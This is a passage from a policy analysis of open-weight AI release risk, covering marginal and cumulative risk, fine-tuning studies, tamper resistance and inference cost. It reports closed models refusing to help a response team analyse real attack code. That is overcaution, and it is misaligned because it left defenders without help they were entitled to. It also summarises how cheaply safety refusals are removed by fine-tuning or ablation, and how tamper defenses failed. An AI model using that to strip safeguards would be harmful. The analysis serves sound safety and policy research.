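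The short lag makes closed models useful as an early warning. In 2024, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* suggested monitoring them for this purpose. Estimates of the lag at the time included six months to a year and about a year and a half. The lag is now shorter, so a regulator that sees a dangerous skill in a closed model may have only a few months to prepare for an open-weight model with the same skill.

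### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small was among the most capable models available in July 2026, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes the company's answer.

In each area of the company's own tests, both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also covered a wide range of harmful requests, including tasks where the model could use tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, using text, images and audio in 17 languages.

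Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and cybersecurity, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst that others could make the models do, and concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

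Thinking Machines said that a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, customizability or accessibility could make harmful skills easier to use.

Release risk also depends on how many people can run a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3, so few people can run it themselves. A model that runs on a laptop and matches Kimi K3's score on a virology test would have an open-weight gap of zero, but it would give many more people private access to that skill.

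The phrase "in line with" is somewhat ambiguous. Under DeepSeek's rules, a model that matched an average open-weight model would be L1, while one that matched the strongest would be L2 and need a red-line analysis.

### The marginal-risk argument

Both companies rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. For a model that does not advance the frontier, the argument has four premises:

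1. People who might misuse the new model can already get the comparison model.
2. The comparison model helps them just as much with the same harmful tasks.
3. The new model does not make that help cheaper, easier to use or easier to adapt.
4. The comparison model will remain available whether or not the new one comes out.

If all four are true, withholding the new model would prevent little harm. It would also deny researchers and businesses the benefits of a release.

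The premise that attackers already have access to similar capability is much stronger when the comparison model is open-weight, because an attacker using a closed model has to get past the company's filters without losing access.

It is harder to show that two models give equal help. The open-weight models in *BioStudyBench* looked interchangeable until they had data and tools, so a developer needs to test the model it may release and the existing model with the same tools and the same effort, including fine-tuning.

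Thinking Machines' additional factors concern ease of use. Even a small fall in cost or required skill could matter if many people were almost able to carry out an attack.

A model with published weights will stay in circulation, but a company can shut down a hosted model at any time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If a developer had justified an open-weight release by pointing to those models, that justification would no longer apply, but the developer's weights would still be public.

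The argument therefore works best when the comparison model is open-weight. NTIA includes closed models in its baseline for marginal risk, whereas DeepSeek treats matching the best closed models as a reason for its strictest review. DeepSeek's approach seems better suited to a release decision, because a model with published weights would lack the controls that limit misuse of those closed models.

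NTIA also warned that marginal risk would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even if researchers could perfectly predict what future models can do. To estimate it, a developer has to look at test scores and also judge who would use the model, what else they could use and how much harm would follow.

### Small steps that add up

The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each developer can correctly report that its model added little.

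In an invented example, a test measures a dangerous skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and experts set the red line at 60. The strongest open-weight model scores 50, and the strongest closed model scores 70. Four developers each consider it immaterial if a model leads the strongest open-weight model by less than 5 points.

| Release | Score | Lead over the strongest open-weight model at the time | Lead over the starting level of 50 |
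|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 61 | −1 | 11 |

All four developers publish their weights. The best downloadable model now scores 12 points higher than at the start and has crossed the red line, although no single release raised the best score by 5 points or more. A regulator that compared each release with the starting level would have flagged release B.

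DeepSeek's rules would work well for the first part of this sequence. Models A, B and C would all be L2, so each would need a red-line analysis, and C would fail it. But if a developer without such rules released C, DeepSeek could then release D as an L1 model after the usual evaluation, even though D is also above the red line.

Once model C is openly available, withholding the later model D would probably prevent little harm, because attackers could use C. Assessing marginal risk can therefore give the right answer about D without preventing the overall increase in risk. Preventing that increase depended on an earlier decision by the developer of C. A red line works much better if every leading open-weight developer observes one.

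Earlier releases can make later ones more likely, since other developers can study and build on published weights. Commey argues that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 made it easier for several kinds of actors to obtain a comparable model, which shortened any advantage American companies could gain by withholding theirs. The risk of a release should therefore include some of the risk of the later releases it makes more likely, but nobody has a reliable way to decide how much.

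According to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators record each harm's severity, likelihood and uncertainty, as well as the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to it. 观察者网 reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have announced measures to reduce the cyberattack skills of their advanced models, which may slow the rise of the baseline set by models already available.

### A different baseline for each actor

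The comparison so far assumes that everyone can use the same models. Commey drops this assumption in a mathematical model of what withholding a model achieves. A state might steal weights, train its own model or copy the abilities of a hosted one, while a small criminal group might have to wait for a public release.

In Commey's model, each actor finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, measured per year. A higher rate means a shorter wait, and the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. The expected capability that an immediate release adds for that actor, as of a later time t, is:

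added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the actor, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the actor would still have no substitute at time t. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates, with q set to 1 for every actor and t set to one year.

| Actor | Rate of finding a substitute | Average wait | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that already has an equal model | Not applicable | None | 0 |
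| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 1 |

The same release adds nothing for the state and almost the full capability for opportunistic attackers. It also adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers, though this depends on the rates at which each group finds substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, the rate is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, so the release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

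DeepSeek's two references roughly match this difference between actors. A small group can already get the best open-weight model, if it can afford to run it. A state or a well-funded criminal organization might obtain something closer to the best closed models. An L2 model falls between the two references, so it may add little for a state but a lot for a small group.

Added capability does not translate directly into harm, so Commey adjusts each actor's gain for how effectively that actor turns capability into harm or protection. Commey also includes the lasting downside of being unable to recall the weights.

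Defenders can also lack a substitute for an open-weight model, even when closed models are available. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company's response team asked closed models to help analyze the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself.

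The phased releases that DeepSeek considers at L2 are an attempt to help defenders first. Commey calculates the chance that a selected group of defenders deploys protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t is the number of years before the public release. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year delay gives defenders about a 70 percent chance. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4, the chance falls to 11 percent, and even an unlimited delay would barely improve it.

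Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, and giving defenders early access before a public release in 31.3 percent. Keeping the model behind a controlled service was best in 18.3 percent, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it was in the highest quarter.

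Commey chose the ranges behind these percentages for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3 percent. Nobody has measured how long different attackers take to find substitutes, or how much harm comes from people who can act only after a public release. A developer that claims a low marginal risk should therefore name the actors it means and the models each of them can use.

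## Ease of fine-tuning and worst-case capability

People who download an open-weight model can train it further, so a test of the released version may be a poor guide to what the model will do in their hands. "Ease of fine-tuning" looks like a natural indicator of this danger, but the phrase covers two quantities:

removal cost = the data, computing power and skill needed to stop a model from refusing harmful requests

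added skill = score after training for a dangerous task − score with only the refusals removed

A model's safeguards can be very easy to remove even if further training adds almost nothing to its capabilities. Most published evidence concerns safeguard removal because it is much easier to measure than capability gains.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and a little more training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several early results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power. Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about a hundred examples.

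Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the refusals of models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, the share of requests about biological weapons that it complied with rose from 3 to 80 percent. This took 20 training steps of 16 examples each. If an example averages 500 tokens, which is an assumption, the 6ND estimate of the computation is:

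6 × 405 billion × 160,000 tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 30 million times less than the European limit above which a modifier becomes a new provider.

Another method, refusal ablation, edits the weights directly and needs no training. When it worked on a model with at least 7 billion parameters, that model complied with 98 to 100 percent of the biology requests. The models also answered harmless questions about as well as before.

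Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, some of them explicit refusals, but its compliance with the biology requests rose from about 0 to 86 percent. A company that adapts a model for ordinary business could therefore publish an unsafe version without meaning to.

Most attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can download a version from someone who already has. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

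### Whether removal cost tells models apart

The ease of removing a model's safeguards seems to be a poor predictor of hazard, because they are easy to remove from nearly every open-weight model, and the modified models then comply with harmful requests at similar rates.

The results from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* mostly support this argument. As released, Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost none of the biology requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 43 percent. After ablation, they complied with 98 and 99 percent. The number of training steps barely depended on model size. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 10 steps, and the one with 405 billion took 20.

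Refusal scores for newer models are just as uninformative about hazard. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares six open-weight models, including Inkling. On StrongREJECT, a common test of refusals, all six scored between 98.5 and 99.8 percent. On the harmful prompts in another test, FORTRESS, their scores ranged from 36 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78 percent for Inkling. That difference matters to a company offering the unmodified model to customers, but an attacker can remove it by fine-tuning.

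Very large models are a partial exception. Dombrowski and colleagues, with eight H100 chips, could not produce a good ablated version of Llama 3.1 405B. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. But it also points out that one modified copy can reach many users. The difficulty of fine-tuning therefore protects only until one capable person publishes a modified model, though anyone who wants to run that model still needs the hardware.

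The argument therefore holds for current models. A developer deciding on a release should assume that the model's refusals have already been removed and test it in that state. The cost of removing refusals would become a useful indicator of risk if a developer found a way to make them expensive to remove.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Several research groups have tried to build such models. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make tampering expensive. To measure success, testers need to choose a harmful score that counts as a break and a general score that the model must keep. Then:

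tamper resistance = lowest cost, over all possible attacks, of reaching the harmful score while keeping the general score

The effort needed to fine-tune a model can be measured in training steps, examples, FLOP or dollars, and the choice of unit affects comparisons between models. With the same examples, one step on a dense model with 405 billion parameters takes about 405 times as much computation as one on a dense model with 1 billion. The skill an attacker needs is harder to quantify.

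The requirement to keep a general score matters because some attacks damage the model. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the harmful examples, the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93 to 70 percent. After ablation it was 92 percent. A tester who tried only fine-tuning could have wrongly concluded that removing this model's refusals always makes it much less useful. The damage was smaller in larger models, with Llama 3.1 405B falling only from 97 to 92 percent.

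Testers can't try every attack, so the resistance they measure is either correct or too high. Suppose a safeguard survives 5,000 training steps with one group's settings, but someone else's settings break it in 50. The first group would report a resistance 100 times too high.

Published defenses have often failed for this reason. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that two well-known defenses, TAR and SEAM, had been tested against too narrow a range of threats, and that simple variations of the attacks got past them.

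*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a harder and more uniform test. It subjected 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, to nine kinds of tampering. It varied each attack's settings separately for each model, as a determined attacker would, and measured both safety and remaining ability. Most defenses added after pretraining failed.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data seems to last longer than other safeguards, at least for technical knowledge, because the model never learns the information the attacker wants. A claim that another safeguard resists tampering should count for little in a release decision until outsiders have tried to break that safeguard with attacks its designers did not choose.

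### The safety gap and scale

Dombrowski and colleagues also measured how far a test of the released version understates what a stripped model can do:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × share of harmful requests answered

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability as released

They multiplied separately measured accuracy and compliance rates because they knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. The accuracy comes from the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves. The table gives the products for the Llama models, calculated from the published figures.

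| Model | As released | After fine-tuning | Safety gap after fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Not available |

The gap roughly doubles, from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Apart from the 70B model, the released versions all score close to zero, so testing only those would show almost no sign that larger models are more dangerous. Accuracy rises from 57 to 85 percent with model size, but the larger models also refuse reliably enough to hide this increase.

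A wider gap does not always mean a more dangerous model, though. The gap narrows at 70B because the released version of that model refuses less often, even though its stripped version is more capable than the stripped 8B model. Refusals affect the gap more strongly in the Qwen family. The 1.5B model scores 0.50 as released and 0.60 after ablation, a gap of about 0.10. The 72B model scores 0.18 as released and 0.82 after ablation, a gap of about 0.65. More than half of the increase in the gap comes from the larger model's better refusals.

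The stripped score is therefore the better indicator of hazard. A developer could shrink the gap by teaching a model to refuse less, without making anyone safer. The stripped score is still a rough proxy. Dombrowski and colleagues studied just two families, and they warn that the product may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also did not train any model to get better at a dangerous task, so their results don't estimate how much skill such training would add.

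### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate worst-case capability before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to specialist data and a seven-figure budget for computing power. Such an attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. Even the low end of that budget, $1 million, is 5,000 times the $200 it cost to remove Llama 2's refusals.

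OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. In biology, High capability means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both areas, but was already treating its newer product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues first used further reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They also trained the biology version to browse the web and answer specialist questions. Part of the training focused on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where early versions were furthest behind human experts.

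OpenAI compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It ran four tests itself.

| Test | Subject | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
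| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failed steps in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly above all three |

In the Gryphon test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The released version was therefore the wrong one to examine for worst-case capability. On debugging protocols, however, the fine-tuned version remained below the experts.

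SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, which were earlier or similar versions of the ones Reflection AI later used for Beam. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges and in five simulated computer networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

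The model gained a good deal in biology and almost nothing in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on that kind of work before release.

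Other ways of drawing out hacking skill added no more than 4 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but making them against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also judged that the release was unlikely to advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models significantly, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

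### What critics said about the decision

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including adding the training on protocol errors and rerunning ProtocolQA after fixing faults that had inflated scores. METR considered five of its six most urgent points settled.

The remaining urgent point was that OpenAI had no published rule for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. If the skill ProtocolQA tests was what kept a model below High, readers need to know how close gpt-oss-120b came to the threshold, and why it was set there, to assess the verdict.

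METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft that concerned these thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Because of the attacker it assumes, OpenAI's study also does not cover a case METR describes, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. Others could then build on a much more capable model than any that OpenAI tested.

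Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing standard, used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The last objection is correct insofar as METR and the other reviewers could advise OpenAI but could not stop the release. OpenAI also did not ask them whether it should release the weights. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, so OpenAI was at least more open about its reasoning than they were.

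Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with other open-weight models. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not the others, which makes its lead look larger than it would be if attackers improved every model equally. This error overstates the added risk of releasing the model, so it favors caution. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because small increases can add up over a series of releases.

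### The Inkling study

Thinking Machines ran its own fine-tuning study before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Inkling's model card says the company tested both the ordinary version and "refusal-suppressed variants" for knowledge of, and practical help with, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same method.

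Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that the release was unlikely to add material risk is plausible, since other open-weight models beat Inkling on many general tests. But it is much harder to check than OpenAI's conclusion. The model cards give no dangerous-capability scores for the variants, no training budget and no description of an assumed attacker, and they don't mention training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. The company says the study tried to draw out worst-case capabilities, but if it only suppressed refusals, it measured the capabilities the models already had and not those that further training could add.

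### How far a developer's test limits what outsiders could do

A worst-case fine-tuning test comes closer to hazard than the other indicators, because hazard includes whatever people can do with the weights after modifying them. But the test produces a lower limit on what is possible:

score in the developer's test ≤ best score any outsider could reach

How close a fine-tuning test comes to a model's true worst-case capability depends partly on who runs it. OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement learning methods and data that a novice could not have assembled. Few criminals could have done better in 2025, so the result was probably close to the most they could get from the model. It is weaker evidence of what a state or a rival AI company could do. A small developer with less fine-tuning skill than its likely attackers can't establish a convincing limit, even if its test is honest.

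Wallace and colleagues also describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. The cybersecurity set, for example, had no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team used simple tools and did not try further pretraining, which might have supplied missing knowledge. An outsider with a large private collection of laboratory records or attack code could have better training data than OpenAI had.

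Models also differ in how much they can still improve, so added skill distinguishes them better than removal cost does. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss-120b through extensive reinforcement learning, so a little more training improved it only slightly. A model released straight after pretraining could gain much more, as DeepSeek's base model did in mathematics when reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero. Reflection's Beam was still improving when its training ended. For models like these, a short test by the developer could miss much of the possible gain.

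Outsiders also have more time. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, whereas people who downloaded the weights can keep trying for years with methods nobody had in 2025. How much this matters depends on the kind of risk. For marginal risk, the test result mainly has to stay valid until a better open-weight model comes out, because an attacker in late 2026 has little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss-120b when stronger ones are available. For an absolute red line, the result has to stay valid indefinitely, because a model that crosses the line in its third year is still public.

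A developer can learn more by letting others fine-tune a model before its weights are public. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary access and an open release. Customers train the model with their own data on the company's servers, and the company can monitor them and withdraw access. They bring data and ideas that the developer lacks. But this stage won't reveal what a careful attacker would do, since the attacker would wait until the weights could be downloaded.

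The developer should also leave a margin between its worst-case score and the level it considers too dangerous. Nobody has established how wide that margin should be, but researchers could estimate it from old releases. For example, they could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b with the best methods of 2026, repeat OpenAI's tests where the questions are available, and compare the scores with those from August 2025. The difference would show how far outsiders could have exceeded one careful developer's estimate in a little over a year.

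## Inference cost per task and the hardware needed

Someone who has modified a model for a dangerous task still needs hardware or money for inference, which means running the trained model. The cost ranges from almost nothing on a laptop to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server. If a dangerous skill is expensive to use, fewer people can use it, so inference cost could help indicate release risk. But the cost depends on the task as well as the model, and it changes quickly.

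### Cost per completed task

Companies usually charge for inference by the million tokens. This price is a poor guide to what a result costs, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. A better measure is:

cost per completed task = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that the attempt succeeds

In a hypothetical example, a model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds once in 200 attempts costs $20 per completed task, while a model that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $8 per completed task.

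The formula assumes that the user can recognize a success for free. If checking costs money, it belongs in the calculation:

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

If each check costs $10 in labor, the cheap model costs $2,020 per completed task and the expensive one $28. In hacking, checking is often nearly free because a program can test whether an attack worked. In biology, it may require a laboratory experiment, so a model that fails often is much less useful there, even if it is cheap to run.

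The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. With a 1 percent chance each time, 300 attempts would produce at least one success about 95 percent of the time. But an average success rate can combine tasks the model always solves with tasks it never solves, and more attempts don't help with the latter.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo shows how much cost per task depends on the success rate and the task. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks that came from its own businesses and had been kept out of the training data. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that Ergo cost a tenth as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5, which implies about $14 per task for Opus.

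| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | $1.41 | 65.4% | $2.16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.58 | 58.6% | $2.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About $14 | 85.3% | About $17 |

Opus costs ten times as much per attempt but only about eight times as much per completed task. The Rundown AI advises companies to include retries and human review in such comparisons. If checking an attempt cost more than about $40, Opus would be cheaper per completed task.

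The cost ranking of the open-weight models also depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo succeeded 21.3 percent of the time and Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7 percent. If each attempt cost the same as in the software test, a completed task would cost $6.62 with Ergo and $4.43 with Kimi.

None of these tests measures a dangerous skill. To estimate what an attacker would pay, a developer needs the model's success rate on the dangerous task itself.

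### How much memory a model needs

The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on the memory its weights take up:

memory for weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The computer also needs working memory for the text being processed and for intermediate results. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the total memory needed at around 20 percent more than the weights alone. Long texts can take more. For Llama 3.1 405B, a text of the maximum length adds 123 gigabytes.

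OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, and most of them take up about 4.25 bits each:

gpt-oss-120b: 117 × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 62 GB, or about 75 GB with working memory

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. Ergo needs about 750 gigabytes once working memory is included. Only 55 billion parameters are active for each token, but different tokens use different experts, so all the parameters should be in memory for the model to run fast.

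The table matches three open-weight models with consumer, workstation and server hardware. The desktop price comes from Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026), and the server price comes from Gupta. Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026) lists the rental prices of the two data-center chips, Nvidia's H100 and H200, as of October 8. The consumer card's rental price comes from GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*.

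| Model | Memory needed | Suitable hardware | Purchase price | Rental price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | About 24 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming card (32 GB) | Under $2,500 in 2025 | From $0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 75 GB | Desktop computer with 192 GB, or one H100 (80 GB) | $6,799 for the desktop | $2.73 for the H100 |
| Ergo | About 750 GB | Server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) | $400,000 to $500,000 | About $29 |

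Very large models can also run on linked desktops, though slowly. NVIDIA (2026) ran GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, on eight of its DGX Spark machines, each with 128 gigabytes of memory. They produced 31 tokens per second for a single user. Amazon's own service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens per second.

### Renting a server or using a host

Few people can spend $400,000 on a server, but renting one is much cheaper for a short job. At Mills's prices, renting eight H200s for a weekend costs about $1,400, and the purchase price would cover 19 to 24 months of continuous rental. GPUTable lists H200s from $1.00 an hour, which would bring the weekend's cost below $400, though the provider can probably interrupt the job at that price.

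Hosted access is cheaper still. Two days after Ergo's release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers for the model. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, 10 percent less than Amazon.

A rented server offers more privacy than a host but less than the user's own hardware. The rental company knows the customer's account and how long the chips ran, but it usually doesn't see the prompts.

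Running a model without a host's oversight tends to cost more. Gupta cites a test in which running Ergo on a rented server cost about twice as much as using Amazon's service. In Downing's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (2026), a company paid $13,200 a month for four chips, twice its bill for Claude, and couldn't match DeepSeek's own list price. Hosts can charge less because they share each machine among many customers, which raises its total output. NVIDIA's desktop cluster, for example, produced a total of 67 tokens per second for eight simultaneous users, more than twice as many as for one.

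Paying double is hardly an obstacle for an attacker with a small job, but the cost matters more to someone who needs a server for months.

The developer has little control over which hosts offer its model or how carefully they monitor its use. Ergo's license requires a company to make a separate agreement with Amazon before selling access to the model, but only if the company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Smaller hosts don't need this agreement, although the license's acceptable use policy still applies to them.

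### How fast the price of a capability falls

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, or about fourfold a year. These figures don't account for the newer models being more capable.

Estimates that adjust for capability still differ. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the quality-adjusted price of inference fell by 71 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A result that costs $100 today would cost $29 after a year at the first rate, and $10 to $20 at the second. Epoch AI also found large declines, which varied considerably between tasks.

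Most of the decline comes from new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also tracked the prices of models already on the market, which fell by only 14 percent a year. When weighted by usage, these prices rose by about 11 percent because introductory discounts on two popular models had ended.

Cheaper chips probably explain little of the recent decline. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $25,000 in early 2025, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* uses about $40,000 for 2026. These figures come from different sellers, so the comparison is rough. Mills reports that the rental price of one older chip, the L40S, rose from $0.88 to $0.97 an hour in September.

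The price of the hardware needed for a given test score has fallen even faster in some cases. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight H100s, worth $200,000. Qwen3.5-9B came out less than two years after Llama 3.1 405B and scores higher on MMLU-Pro. It needs about 22 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on the gaming card in the table, which costs about one-eightieth as much as the eight H100s.

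That is an extreme case, and a test score can exaggerate what a small model can do. In 2025, Epoch AI compared models more broadly and found that a single RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer. The lag is probably also longer for skills that depend on obscure facts, since larger models store more of them.

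Open-weight models that need a server catch up with closed models sooner than those that can run on a gaming computer. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. If this lag and the one for gaming computers still hold, a new skill would be available on rented servers about four months after it first appeared in a closed model, and on a gaming computer within about a year.

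### Why a cost estimate expires

A cost estimate made at release therefore applies to a particular model, task and date. Suppose a developer finds that a harmful task costs $10,000 per success and argues that few attackers could pay this. If the 71 percent rate applied to that task, the cost after t years would be:

cost after t years = $10,000 × 0.29ᵗ

The task would cost $2,900 after one year and about $840 after two. Commercial prices may not be a good guide to the cost of harmful tasks, but the developer would need some reason to expect that cost to fall more slowly.

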